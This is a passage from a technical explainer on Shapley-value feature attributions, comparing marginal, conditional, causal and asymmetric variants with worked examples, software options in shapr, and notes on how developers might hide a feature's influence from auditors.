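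Taufiq and colleagues prove a related result. Adding a constant K to the output outside a region that contains most of the data shifts the average prediction v(∅) by K times the share of people outside the region. A large enough K can make this shift as large as one likes. This matters little for a lender's model whose outputs are probabilities, because changing them for one applicant in a thousand moves the average prediction by at most 0.001.

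Yeh and colleagues also ran an experiment on census data. They built a small bias into a network by adding 0.1 times the value of sex to the income it learned to predict. They then trained a second version to reverse the influence of sex in regions with little data. The two versions made the same prediction in over 99% of test cases. The attribution for sex turned negative under the marginal rule and fell by more than half with a sampling estimate of the conditional values.

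Yeh and colleagues report output differences of about 0.07 where the predictions disagreed and 0.01 elsewhere, which puts the limit above at roughly 0.02. The original bias was also small, so a real change of that size could account for some of the drop. The estimator probably contributed as well. It weighted each row by a detector's score for how realistic the row was, and Yeh and colleagues set a minimum score of 0.01, so even impossible rows kept some weight in the average.

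For the surrogate method, altering the surrogate itself also cut the attribution for sex by more than half. The surrogate's error on validation data barely changed, from 0.0278 to 0.0277, so an auditor who received the surrogate from the developer could not have detected the alteration from its error. She can avoid this attack by training the surrogate herself, which requires only a representative sample of real cases and the model's outputs for them.

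## What are causal Shapley values?

Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the model doesn't use if that feature is correlated with one it does use, whatever the reason for the correlation. Causal Shapley values credit an unused feature only if it influences one that the model uses. For example, if a rental model uses only temperature, season still gets credit because it affects temperature. If the model uses only season, temperature gets no credit, even though the correlation is the same.

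### Setting features instead of observing them

Heskes and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and change only the value function:

$$v_{\text{caus}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right]=\int f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,P(x_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S))\,dx_{\bar S}$$

The value v(S) is the model's average output when we set the features in S to their values in the case we want to explain and let the other features respond as the causal graph implies.

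Causal Shapley values divide the same total as the marginal and conditional rules, and they still satisfy the four Shapley properties. A null player is now a feature that contributes neither directly nor through other features.

An invented example shows how the three rules differ. Suppose half of all days fall in winter and half in summer, and 20% of winter days and 80% of summer days are warm. A model predicts 2,000 bike rentals, plus 2,000 if the day is warm, plus 1,000 if it is summer. The average prediction is 3,500. We want to explain the prediction of 4,000 for a warm winter day.

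If we set the season to winter, the chance of a warm day is 20%, and the average output is 2,000 + 0.2 × 2,000 = 2,400. If we set the temperature to warm, the season is still equally likely to be winter or summer, and the average output is 4,500. The conditional rule gives 4,800 for the temperature coalition, because a warm day is probably a summer day. The marginal rule gives 3,000 for the season coalition, because it draws temperatures from the whole year.

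| Rule | v({season}) | v({temperature}) | φ for season | φ for temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3,000 | 4,500 | −500 | 1,000 |
| Conditional | 2,400 | 4,800 | −950 | 1,450 |
| Causal | 2,400 | 4,500 | −800 | 1,300 |

The causal rule gives season the same effect on temperature as the conditional rule does. Like the marginal rule, it gives temperature no effect on season.

The average is of the model's output, f, not of the number of bikes people hire. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses the real outcome Y instead, with v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], and treats "do-Shapley value" and "causal Shapley value" as synonyms. The two versions agree if the model outputs the true expected outcome for every combination of features, the outcome affects none of the features, and no hidden factor affects both the features and the outcome. An auditor needs the version with f,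 because the version with Y doesn't involve the model.

### Drawing the left-out features from a graph

We can seldom carry out these interventions. Nobody can change the season, and a bank can't assign incomes to its applicants. With a fully known graph that has no loops and no hidden confounders, however, we can calculate what would happen from ordinary data. As in the earlier example of season and temperature, we delete the factors of the features in S from the joint distribution and insert their chosen values in the rest:

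$$P(x_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S))=\prod_{j\notin S}P(x_j\mid x_{pa(j)})$$

Here pa(j) stands for the parents of feature j. Parents in S have the values we set, and the other parents have the values we have already drawn.

For example, suppose that education affects income and that both affect debt. The full distribution is

$$P(\text{education})\,P(\text{income}\mid\text{education})\,P(\text{debt}\mid\text{education},\text{income})$$

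To find v(S) for the coalition that contains only an income of 18,000, we delete the middle factor. We draw an education level from the whole population, then a debt from people with that education and an income of 18,000, and run the model on the completed row. We repeat this many times and average the outputs. Under the conditional rule, we would draw the education level from people who earn 18,000. Here we draw it from the whole population because changing someone's salary would not change the schooling they have already had.

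The graph also reduces the number of distributions to estimate. The conditional rule requires a separate distribution of the left-out features for each coalition, while this formula uses the same n factors for every coalition, one per feature. However, someone has to supply the graph. Heskes and colleagues consider a complete graph unrealistic in practice and also give a version for partly known graphs.

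### Direct and indirect effects

When feature i joins a coalition S, two things change. The model now receives the actual value of i instead of a random one, and the features that are still left out respond to the fact that someone has set i. Heskes and colleagues separate these two changes. Let T be the set of features that come after i in the ordering, and define an intermediate average in which only the first change has happened:

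$$m=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,x_i,X_T)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right]$$

The contribution of i then splits into two parts:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=\underbrace{m-v(S)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{v(S\cup\{i\})-m}_{\text{indirect}}$$

Averaging each part over all orderings gives a direct and an indirect effect that add up to the attribution of i.

In the rental example, suppose season joins first. The average output starts at 3,500. If we set the season to winter but still draw temperatures from the whole year, it falls to 3,000, so the direct effect is −500. If we then draw winter temperatures instead, it falls to 2,400, so the indirect effect is −600. If season joins second, the temperature is already fixed, so the whole contribution of −500 is direct. Averaged over the two orders, the direct effect is −500 and the indirect effect is −300, which add up to the −800 in the table.

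All 1,300 of temperature's credit is direct, because temperature doesn't affect the season. The marginal rule gives temperature 1,000. The causal credit is higher because a warm day is unusual in winter, so once we have set the season to winter, the warmth adds 1,600 to the average output instead of 1,000.

One can split conditional attributions in the same way by observing features instead of setting them. Temperature then gets an indirect effect of 150 through season, even though temperature does not affect the season.

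Marginal attributions have no indirect part, because the marginal rule draws the features in T from their usual distribution whether or not i is known. So m equals v(S ∪ {i}), and the second bracket is zero for every model and ordering. A feature that acts only through other features gets no credit. Heskes and colleagues give genetic markers as an example of root causes with strong indirect effects that marginal Shapley values ignore.

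The split into direct and indirect effects uses an intermediate average that pairs winter with temperatures from the whole year, including some that rarely or never occur in winter. The split can therefore depend on unrealistic inputs even when the sum of the two effects does not.

### Four causal structures behind the same data

The same data can call for different explanations, depending on what causes what. Heskes and colleagues show this with the linear model f = βx₂ from the first section, where the expected value of X₂ given x₁ is αx₁. Four structures could produce these data:

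| Structure | Arrows | Example (X₁, X₂, prediction) | Does setting X₁ change X₂? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | X₁ → X₂ | season, temperature, bike rentals | yes |
| Fork | X₂ → X₁ | temperature, season, hotel occupancy | no |
| Confounder | X₁ ← Z → X₂ | obesity, sleep apnoea, hours of sleep | no |
| Cycle | X₁ ⇄ X₂ | obesity, sleep apnoea, hours of sleep | yes |

The last two rows are alternative causal explanations for the same features. In one, a genetic predisposition Z causes both conditions. In the other, each condition makes the other worse, and Heskes and colleagues describe this as the more common assumption.

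The calculation is short because most of the values of v are the same in every case. The average prediction v(∅) is 0. Once x₂ is known, so is the output, which means that v({2}) and v({1,2}) both equal βx₂. Only v({1}) can vary, and the Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,v(\{1\}),\qquad \phi_2=\beta x_2-\tfrac12\,v(\{1\})$$

Under the causal rule, v({1}) is β times the expected value of X₂ after someone sets X₁ to x₁. Setting X₁ changes X₂ in the chain and the cycle, so v({1}) = αβx₁, but it doesn't in the fork and the confounder structure, so v({1}) = 0. The conditional rule gives αβx₁ for all four structures because it uses only the data, and the marginal rule gives 0 for all four.

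If we also allow explanations that consider only one of the two orderings, there are three possible patterns of credit:

| Pattern | φ₁ (all indirect) | φ₂ (all direct) |
|---|---|---|
| D: direct effects only | 0 | βx₂ |
| E: indirect effect split evenly | ½αβx₁ | βx₂ − ½αβx₁ |
| R: indirect effect goes to the root cause | αβx₁ | βx₂ − αβx₁ |

The next table shows which method gives which pattern. It follows the overview in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a set of slides by Bucur, who co-wrote the original paper. "Symmetric" means that the average includes all orderings, and "asymmetric" means that it includes only those in which causes come before their effects.

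| Shapley values | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | D | D | D | D |
| Conditional, symmetric | E | E | E | E |
| Conditional, asymmetric | R | D | E | E |
| Causal, symmetric | E | D | D | E |
| Causal, asymmetric | R | D | D | E |

If we want a causal explanation, the symmetric conditional values are wrong for both the fork and the confounder. In the fork, they give temperature credit in a hotel model that uses only the season, although heating the street would not change the season. In the confounder structure, if only the predisposition links obesity and apnoea, losing weight would not cure the apnoea, so obesity should get no credit for a prediction based on apnoea alone.

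Numbers make it easiest to compare the patterns for the chain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model predicts 100 more rentals for each degree above the yearly average, and that a day in October and a day in December are both 2 degrees below that average. The prediction for both days is then 200 rentals below average. The normal temperature in October equals the yearly average, and in December it is 10 degrees lower.

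| Pattern | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| E | 0 | −200 | −500 | +300 |
| R | 0 | −200 | −1,000 | +800 |

Pattern D gives the same explanation for both days. Patterns E and R give the December day a penalty for the season and a bonus for being mild, while they treat the October day as just a little cold.

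The causal and conditional rules agree about the chain here only because the model ignores season. Let the model instead be β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where x₁ is season and x₂ is temperature, and let α₂x₂ be the expected value of X₁ among cases with X₂ = x₂. The derivation by Heskes and colleagues then implies that the conditional rule moves ½β₁α₂x₂ more credit from season to temperature than the causal rule does. Temperature gets this credit as evidence about the season. The amount is proportional to β₁, the weight the model gives to season, so it is zero when the model ignores season.

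### Asymmetric Shapley values

Another way to use causal knowledge is to change the orderings and leave the value function alone. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed this in work that predates causal Shapley values. They keep the conditional value function and average only over the set K of orderings in which every known cause comes before its effects:

$$\phi_i^{\text{asym}}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{R\in K}\left[v(S_i^R\cup\{i\})-v(S_i^R)\right]$$

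A cause is then credited with what it adds while its effects are still unknown, and an effect with what it adds once its causes are known. If we know nothing about causes, K contains all orderings and the result is ordinary conditional Shapley values. Frye, Rowat and Feige also consider the reverse order, with effects first, which favours immediate causes over root causes.

Frye, Rowat and Feige deliberately drop symmetry but keep the other three Shapley properties. Efficiency holds because the contributions in any single ordering add up to v(N) − v(∅), and linearity and the null-player property also hold. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information, so symmetry requires equal credit for both, but one might prefer to give all the credit to the cause.

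Their test on census records shows how much the order can matter. They trained a neural network to predict high income, then used only the orderings that place age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. One in 495 orderings does this. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small attribution with all orderings, but the largest of any feature in the asymmetric version. Because it came before marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, it was credited with the information it shares with them.

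In a second test, a network classified one-second recordings of brain activity as showing a seizure or not. Each recording had 178 time steps, and chronological order allowed only one ordering of them. The asymmetric attributions fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, whereas the symmetric ones stayed within a factor of ten over the whole recording. The recordings were arbitrary snapshots from longer periods, so no part of the signal was systematically more informative than the rest. The early steps got the credit because they came first. The asymmetric attributions are therefore useful for finding out how soon the network could have reached its answer, but they reveal little about which parts of the signal it uses.

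One can combine the asymmetric orderings with the causal value function as well. For a fully known graph without hidden confounders, this makes no difference, as *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also notes. The reason is that every coalition in these orderings is ancestral, meaning that it contains every cause, within the graph, of each of its members. For an ancestral coalition S, the distribution of the known features is the product of their own factors. Dividing the joint distribution by it leaves

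$$P(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)=\frac{\prod_{j}P(x_j\mid x_{pa(j)})}{\prod_{j\in S}P(x_j\mid x_{pa(j)})}=\prod_{j\notin S}P(x_j\mid x_{pa(j)})$$

which is the interventional formula. Observing these features and setting them have the same consequences for the rest.

A hidden confounder breaks this equality. In the example of obesity and sleep apnoea, neither feature precedes the other, so both orderings remain. The asymmetric conditional values then give obesity half of αβx₁ whether the two conditions cause each other or share a cause. The causal value function distinguishes these cases without discarding any orderings. Heskes and colleagues therefore argue that asymmetric orderings are unnecessary for including causal knowledge, although one may still want them for other reasons.

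They also point out a drawback of losing symmetry. For example, a model might output 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1, with all four combinations equally common. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4 under all the symmetric rules. Adding an arrow from X₁ to X₂ with a strength of zero changes nothing in the data or in the world, but the asymmetric rule then has to put X₁ first. Knowing X₁ alone leaves the average output at 1/2, so X₁ gets 0 and X₂ gets 1/2. The symmetric causal values are still 1/4 each.

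Heskes and colleagues confirmed this in networks trained on 100 data points, using 100 runs for each strength of the arrow. As the strength rose from zero, the symmetric causal values for the two features gradually moved apart, whereas the asymmetric values were already far apart at zero. So adding an arrow just to be safe can completely change an asymmetric explanation, even if the true effect is negligible.

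### Two days with the same temperature

Heskes and colleagues tried the method on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on 80% of the days. The model had seven features: the number of days since January 2011, two variables for the time of year, temperature, "feels like" temperature, wind speed and humidity. They assumed a causal order of long-term trend, then season, then weather.

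Under the marginal rule, the explanations depended mostly on temperature. The causal values gave season much more of the credit for high predictions in summer and low ones in winter.

The clearest comparison involves two days in 2012:

| | 10 October | 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 13 °C | 13.27 °C |
| Predicted rentals | 6,117 | 6,241 |
| For the time of year | cool, with few rentals | mild, with many rentals |

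(The first day is probably 9 October, the date in Bucur's slides and in a later replication.)

Marginal Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature. Asymmetric conditional values put most of the weight on the time of year. Symmetric causal values put weight on both temperature and time of year, and explained the two days differently. Heskes and colleagues consider the symmetric causal explanation the most natural of the three.

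Their comparison left out the symmetric conditional values. Olsen, in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, a guide to the *shapr* package, repeated it with those values and found them "extremely similar" to the symmetric causal ones. The example therefore counts against marginal values but doesn't favor causal values over conditional ones. The two may be similar because, in the linear formulas, the extra term in the conditional rule depends on how much the model uses season directly, and the small marginal attributions for season suggest that this model uses it little. A fork or a confounder would have been a better test, because there the two rules disagree even if the model ignores the first feature.

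The paper's supplement has a second example, in which a small neural network predicts cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease from seven features. A causal graph changes little when features are only weakly dependent on each other, as these were, and the symmetric causal values were similar to the marginal ones. The asymmetric values put more emphasis on APOE4, a genetic risk factor, because they give it all the credit for its effect through amyloid beta, a protein associated with the disease.

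### Do people explain things this way?

Neither example has a correct answer to check the attributions against. Heskes and colleagues appeal instead to research on how people explain events. According to the norm theory of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, people compare what happened with a more normal alternative. A Shapley value similarly compares the prediction when a feature is known with the average prediction when it isn't. The distribution of the left-out features determines what counts as normal. Under the marginal rule, the normal temperature is the same all year, but most people would call 13 °C mild for December and cool for early October.

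This is a good reason to take the season into account, but it doesn't determine how to divide the credit between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues cite two further ideas, which support different methods. One, which they trace to the philosopher David Lewis, is that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which fits an average over all orderings. The other, from the psychologist Barbara Spellman, is that people tend to credit or blame the root cause when events follow each other in time, which fits the asymmetric version. Heskes and colleagues conclude that the choice may depend on the context. They suggest asymmetric causal values where the order in time is clear, and symmetric ones where the causal assumptions may be wrong.

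The paper did not test causal Shapley values on people, and leaves it to future user studies to find out whether they meet the needs of potential users. The reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, were divided. One reviewer found the split into direct and indirect effects inspiring. Another thought the experiments were insufficient, but mainly objected that the paper had not justified the approach well enough.

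## How are causal Shapley values computed from a partly known causal graph?

Heskes and colleagues designed a practical version of their method for people who know only the rough causal order of the features. For example, few people could draw a complete causal graph for loan applicants, but many could say that age comes before education and education before income. This version requires that rough order, one extra piece of information about each group of features, and ordinary training data.

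### What the user supplies

The user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. Features go into the same group if the user can't say which of them causes which. A feature may influence those in later groups but not earlier ones.

For each group with more than one feature, the user also states why its features vary together, beyond what the earlier groups explain. Either they share a hidden cause or they influence each other. Here is an invented example for loan applicants:

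| Group | Features | Why they vary together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | age | (only one feature) |
| 2 | education, postcode | hidden common cause: family background affects both |
| 3 | income, debt | mutual influence: income limits how much people can borrow, and repayments affect how much they work |

The result is a chain graph, in which arrows run from group to group and undirected lines join the features within a group. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor for each group τ:

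$$P(X)=\prod_{\tau}P(X_\tau\mid X_{pa(\tau)})$$

Here pa(τ) stands for the parents of the group τ. If the user knows only the order of the groups, the parents are all the features in earlier groups.

When we set one feature in a group, whether the others change depends on why the features are dependent. In the example, giving someone a degree does not change her postcode, but changing her income does affect her debt.

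In the bike example, the groups were trend, season and weather. Heskes and colleagues assumed that the two season variables had a hidden common cause. They did not know how to represent the relations among the four weather variables, so they assumed that these influenced one another.

### The interventional formula

To compute v(S), we need the distribution of the left-out features after someone sets the features in S. Theorem 1 of Heskes and colleagues expresses it in terms of ordinary conditional distributions, which we can estimate from data:

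$$P(X_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S))=\prod_{\tau\in\mathcal T_{\text{conf}}}P(X_{\tau\cap\bar S}\mid X_{pa(\tau)\cap\bar S},\,x_{pa(\tau)\cap S})\;\times\prod_{\tau\in\mathcal T_{\text{mut}}}P(X_{\tau\cap\bar S}\mid X_{pa(\tau)\cap\bar S},\,x_{pa(\tau)\cap S},\,x_{\tau\cap S})$$

The first product covers the groups with a hidden common cause, and the second covers those with mutual influence. Each factor gives the distribution of the left-out features in one group, τ ∩ S̄, given the group's parents, whose values we have either already drawn or set. The factors in the second product also condition on $x_{\tau\cap S}$, the known features in the same group, because these affect the group's left-out features only under mutual influence.

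The proof uses the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for rewriting probabilities that involve interventions. Roughly, rule 1 lets us drop an observation that adds no information. Rule 2 lets us replace an intervention with an observation when both have the same consequences, and rule 3 lets us drop an intervention that has no effect. The argument has four steps:

1. Write the distribution after the intervention as one factor per group, given all earlier groups. By rule 1, each factor depends only on the group's parents.
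2. Use rule 3 to drop interventions on later groups, which cannot affect this one, and on earlier groups that affect it only through its parents.
3. Use rule 2 to replace interventions on the parents with observations. This step requires that no hidden cause links a group to its parents.
4. Deal with interventions inside the group. If its features share a hidden cause, rule 3 removes them. If its features influence each other, rule 2 turns them into observations.

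Mutual influence is a stronger assumption than it sounds, because step 4 treats setting a feature and observing it as equivalent. Consider two features that obey X₁ = 0.5X₂ + E₁ and X₂ = 0.5X₁ + E₂, where E₁ and E₂ are independent traits of a person with mean zero and equal variance. If we set X₁ to 1, X₂ averages 0.5, but the theorem would give 0.8, which is the average of X₂ among people whose X₁ happens to be 1. That average is higher because a high X₁ is also a sign of a high E₂.

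Heskes and colleagues rely on an interpretation of chain graphs by the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and Thomas Richardson, in which the dependence between features is the equilibrium of a dynamic process. This interpretation suits features that keep adjusting to each other with fresh randomness each time, but not features that also reflect lasting differences between people, as income and debt probably do.

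### Drawing an applicant group by group

Suppose we want v(S) for the coalition of education and income, and the applicant has a degree and earns 18,000. Age, postcode and debt are left out. The theorem gives

$$P(\text{age})\,P(\text{postcode}\mid\text{age})\,P(\text{debt}\mid\text{age},\text{degree},\text{postcode},18{,}000)$$

The algorithm goes through the groups in causal order:

| Group | Feature to draw | Drawn from |
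|---|---|---|
| 1 | age | the whole population |
| 2 | postcode | people of the drawn age |
| 3 | debt | people with the drawn age and postcode, a degree and an income of 18,000 |

One pass might complete the applicant's row with an age of 52, a rural postcode and a debt of 9,000. As before, v(S) is the average output over many such rows. Under the conditional rule, the drawn ages would be lower if many people with a degree and an income of 18,000 were recent graduates.

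The draws depend on what we assume about the groups. If education and postcode influenced each other, we would draw the postcode from people who have a degree and are the age we drew. If income and debt were related only through a hidden common cause, we would ignore the income of 18,000 when drawing the debt.

When several features that share a hidden common cause are left out, the theorem requires us to draw them together, because we haven't broken the link between them. The published pseudocode instead draws them one at a time, with a note that the draws can be independent. This can give the wrong value. Suppose X1 and X2 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always agree because of a hidden cause, and a model outputs 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. The average prediction is 0, so v(∅) should be 0, but independent draws give 1/2.

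### Marginal and conditional values as special cases

Heskes and colleagues derive three corollaries that connect their formula to the other kinds of Shapley value:

- If all features form one group with a hidden common cause, causal Shapley values equal marginal ones. The group has no parents, and the known features have no effect on the others, so the formula reduces to $P(X_{\bar S})$.
- If all features form one group with mutual influence, causal Shapley values equal conditional ones, because the formula reduces to $P(X_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$.
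- If we use only orderings that respect the causal order, and no group has a hidden common cause, causal Shapley values equal asymmetric conditional ones. Any coalition in such an ordering contains whole groups from the start of the causal order and perhaps part of the next one, so setting and observing its features are equivalent, as they were for a fully known graph.

The user's answer about a single group can therefore determine whether the explanation is marginal or conditional. For model A, which outputs X1, and a person with X1 = X2 = 1, the same data give attributions of (1/2, 0) if the two features share a hidden cause and (1/4, 1/4) if they influence each other.

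At the other extreme, if every group contains one feature, the formula becomes the one for a fully known graph. The choice between hidden causes and mutual influence then makes no difference, because no group has both known and left-out features.

### Causal values in *shapr*

The original code by Heskes and colleagues assumed that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. The R package *shapr*, which Jullum and colleagues describe, now computes causal Shapley values with several other estimates of the data distribution as well. Its companion package for Python has the same feature. Three options determine the kind of Shapley value:

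| Shapley values | `asymmetric` | `causal_ordering` | `confounding` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional (the default) | FALSE | none | none |
| Asymmetric conditional | TRUE | list of groups | none |
| Causal | FALSE | list of groups | TRUE or FALSE per group |
| Asymmetric causal | TRUE | list of groups | TRUE or FALSE per group |
| Marginal | FALSE | none | TRUE |

In the bike rental example, `causal_ordering` is `list(1, c(2, 3), c(4:7))` and `confounding` is `c(FALSE, TRUE, FALSE)`. For any group with more than one feature, FALSE means that the features influence each other, so a user who doesn't know whether the group is confounded has no neutral setting.

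The asymmetric versions need far fewer coalitions. With groups of one, two and four features, they use only the 20 of 128 coalitions that are consistent with the causal order. The symmetric causal version uses all 128, or a sample of them.

Computing causal Shapley values requires a method that can sample the left-out features, such as a normal distribution, trees that group similar cases, or a generative model. This rules out the surrogate model, which was the most accurate method for conditional values in tests by Frye and colleagues.

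Heskes and colleagues say that causal Shapley values are no more computationally complex than conditional ones, although both can take considerably more computation than marginal ones. Jullum and colleagues report two reasons why *shapr* needs extra computation in practice. The package handles each coalition separately, so it may estimate the same conditional distribution several times. Also, after the first step, every draw starts from different values, so 1,000 draws require 1,000 separate calls to the estimator for each applicant and step. These calls matter little for the normal distribution but can slow the tree method considerably. Jullum and colleagues recommend the normal distribution or a close relative where it fits, and a generative model otherwise.

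The bike example shows what can happen when the normal distribution does not fit. In Olsen's code, the two variables for the time of year are the cosine and sine of an angle calculated from the number of days since January 2011. This day count is also the trend variable, so the trend determines the season exactly. But over two full years the trend has almost no linear correlation with the cosine, and a normal distribution captures only linear relations, so setting the trend leaves the cosine almost unchanged. With the correct distribution, setting the trend would also fix the season, and the trend would probably receive some of the credit that season gets in the published explanations.

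The squared-error score that *shapr* uses to compare estimation methods would not reliably reveal such a problem. The score is lowest for the true conditional average, so even a perfect estimate of the causal average scores worse when the two averages differ. Users can compare methods for conditional values with this score, but they have no equivalent check for causal values.

### One model for every coalition

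If the complete graph is known, it may include hidden common causes that a chain graph cannot represent. One can then derive a separate formula for each coalition. Take a graph in which age affects education, both affect seniority, and all three affect salary. The expected salary after setting education to e is

$$E[\text{salary}\mid do(\text{education}=e)]=E_{\text{age}}\bigl[E[\text{salary}\mid e,\text{age}]\bigr]$$

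We estimate the average salary for people with education e at each age, then average these averages over the ages in the whole population. The formula for this calculation is called an estimand. Other coalitions may need different estimands and fitted models, and n features have 2ⁿ coalitions.

Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, avoid this by fitting a single structural causal model and using it for every coalition and every applicant. The model has one equation for each variable, which calculates the variable from its parents, any hidden common causes and random noise. They train the equations until the model reproduces the distribution of the data. To set a feature, they replace its equation with a constant, then generate new cases and average the outcome.

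If the graph and the observed distribution determine the answer to a causal question, any model that matches both gives that answer, even if its fitted equations are not the true ones.

Parafita and colleagues mostly write v(S) as an average of the real outcome Y, but they also cover explaining a trained model, with the model's output in place of Y. The graph can then include variables that influence the model's inputs but are not inputs themselves, and these variables can also receive attributions.

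They tested the approach on artificial data with a known causal model, so they could calculate the correct attributions. They repeated the test 30 times and explained 1,000 cases each time. Structural models that matched the data distribution more closely gave more accurate attributions. Models based on normalizing flows, neural networks that transform simple noise into complicated distributions, did best, while a linear model did poorly. The conclusions held when they hid a common cause. Marginal Shapley values were far from the correct causal ones, as expected.

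Parafita and colleagues also found a way to skip some coalitions. In the chain A → B → Y, setting A cannot affect Y once we have set B. So v({A, B}) = v({B}), and we need only three values of v instead of four. In general, their algorithm drops a feature from a coalition if every path from it to the outcome passes through another member. On random graphs with 8 or more features, where each possible arrow had a 25% chance of being present, this made the calculation about ten times as fast as evaluating every sampled coalition afresh. Storing and reusing earlier results accounted for much of that gain, and the new algorithm was about twice as fast as storage alone.

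This doesn't help when all the features are direct inputs of the model, as they usually are in SHAP, because each feature then has its own arrow to the output.

They also tried a graph with 100 features, explaining one case with 1,000 random orderings:

| Method | Run time |
|---|---|
| No stored results | 26 min 1 s |
| Stored results | 25 min 20 s |
| Stored results and skipped coalitions | 21 min 14 s |

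Training the structural model took 16 seconds, and the average estimation error was 0.000271. This was a single run on an easy problem, in which every variable was the mean of its parents plus noise. At the fastest rate, explaining 1,000 applicants one after another would take about two weeks. Parafita and colleagues expect more complex structural models to take longer.

Accuracy is also harder to ensure than in this test. Errors in one generated feature carry over to the features it influences, although some newer models avoid this by generating all the variables at once. Some estimators built for a single causal formula are doubly robust, meaning they stay correct if one of their two fitted parts is wrong, but the single-model approach does not yet have this guarantee. Like *shapr*, it also depends on the user having the right graph.

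### When the data cannot determine the answer

Even a fully known causal graph and unlimited data don't always determine what an intervention would do. A causal quantity is identifiable if all causal models with the same graph and observed distribution give it the same value.

Suppose that X1 may influence X2 and that a hidden cause Z may influence both. In one world, X1 is a coin flip and X2 copies it. In another, Z is a coin flip and both features copy Z. Both worlds fit this graph, though some of its arrows have no effect in each, and X1 and X2 always agree in both. But if someone sets X1 to 1, X2 is always 1 in the first world and is 1 only half of the time in the second. For model B, which outputs X2, v({1}) is therefore either 1 or 1/2, and we can't determine which from any amount of data on real people.

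The chain graphs of Heskes and colleagues avoid this problem by not allowing two features to have both an arrow and a hidden common cause between them. Features in different groups can have an arrow but no hidden cause, and features in the same group can have a hidden cause but no arrow. But education and income can naturally be described as having both, because education raises income and family background affects both. A user of *shapr* has to leave out one of the two connections, and the software then returns a definite number.

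Parafita and colleagues allow such graphs and use an existing algorithm to check whether each coalition's value is identifiable. They check coalitions as they sample them and stop if any value fails. The check is needed because the fitted model would produce a number even for a value that isn't identifiable. If the graph has no hidden common causes, every value passes. For other graphs, they leave to future work a general test that covers all coalitions at once.

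Their result also requires that every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring. Real data often violate this condition. In the loan example, we set education and then draw a postcode without regard to it, so we may get a combination that nobody in the data has. The estimated distribution of debt for people with that combination then depends on how the estimator extrapolates.

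## Can a model still hide a feature from causal Shapley values?

Combinations of features that nobody has cause problems for the estimator and can also let a developer hide a feature's influence. Computing causal Shapley values requires running the model on fewer of these combinations than computing marginal ones, but still on some. In the running example, the graph recovers half of the credit that group membership would otherwise lose. In other cases, a developer can still reduce the attribution to almost zero for a feature that determines every decision.

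### Which inputs the interventional formula produces

Taufiq and colleagues point out that averages under an intervention use inputs that "may lie outside the distribution of training data". The interventional formula shows which inputs these are. Assume a fully known graph without loops or hidden common causes. We set the features in S and draw every other feature given its parents. The probability of a completed row x in the data is then

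$$P(x)=P(x_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S))\;\times\;\prod_{j\in S}P(x_j\mid x_{pa(j)})$$

The left side is how often the row occurs among real people. The first factor on the right is how often we draw the row. Each remaining factor is how often the value of a feature we set occurs among people with the parent values in that row. A row that we draw is therefore impossible exactly when one of the remaining factors is zero, which means that a feature we set has a value its causes never produce.

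Now suppose the coalition is ancestral, meaning it contains every cause of each of its members. The parents of the features we set then also have the applicant's actual values. The factors describe the applicant, a real person, so none of them is zero and every row we draw is realistic. The factors are also the same for every row, so we draw rows in proportion to their real frequency. Setting the known features is then equivalent to observing them, as with the asymmetric orderings. Two models with the same outputs for all real people therefore have the same v(S) for every ancestral coalition.

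If a coalition lacks a cause of one of its members, some known feature on the path from that cause to the member has an unknown parent. We draw this parent without regard to the known feature. If we set the temperature to 25 °C and leave the season open, half of the draws may fall in winter. If we give someone a degree and leave her age open, we may draw a child with a degree. Some of these rows are possible, since some winter days are warm, but the formula doesn't rule out impossible ones.

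A better estimate of the data distribution would not help, because a rule that sets the temperature must not change how the season is drawn. If we drew only seasons that fit the temperature, we would be using the conditional rule again.

### The running example with an arrow

Suppose group membership X1 fully determines X2, so the graph is X1 → X2. For example, X2 might record which of two segregated schools someone attended. Model A still outputs X1 and model B outputs X2, and we explain why a person with X1 = X2 = 1 was refused.

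If we set X1 (group membership) to 1, X2 also becomes 1, and both models output 1. If we set X2 to 1, X1 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so we run the model on (0, 1) half of the time. Model A outputs 0 on that row and model B outputs 1.

| Model | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

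The next table compares these results with those from the other kinds of Shapley value. The asymmetric version uses only the ordering with X1 first, so it does not require v({2}).

| Shapley values | Model A (φ₁, φ₂) | Model B (φ₁, φ₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) |
| Conditional | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Causal | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Asymmetric causal | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) |

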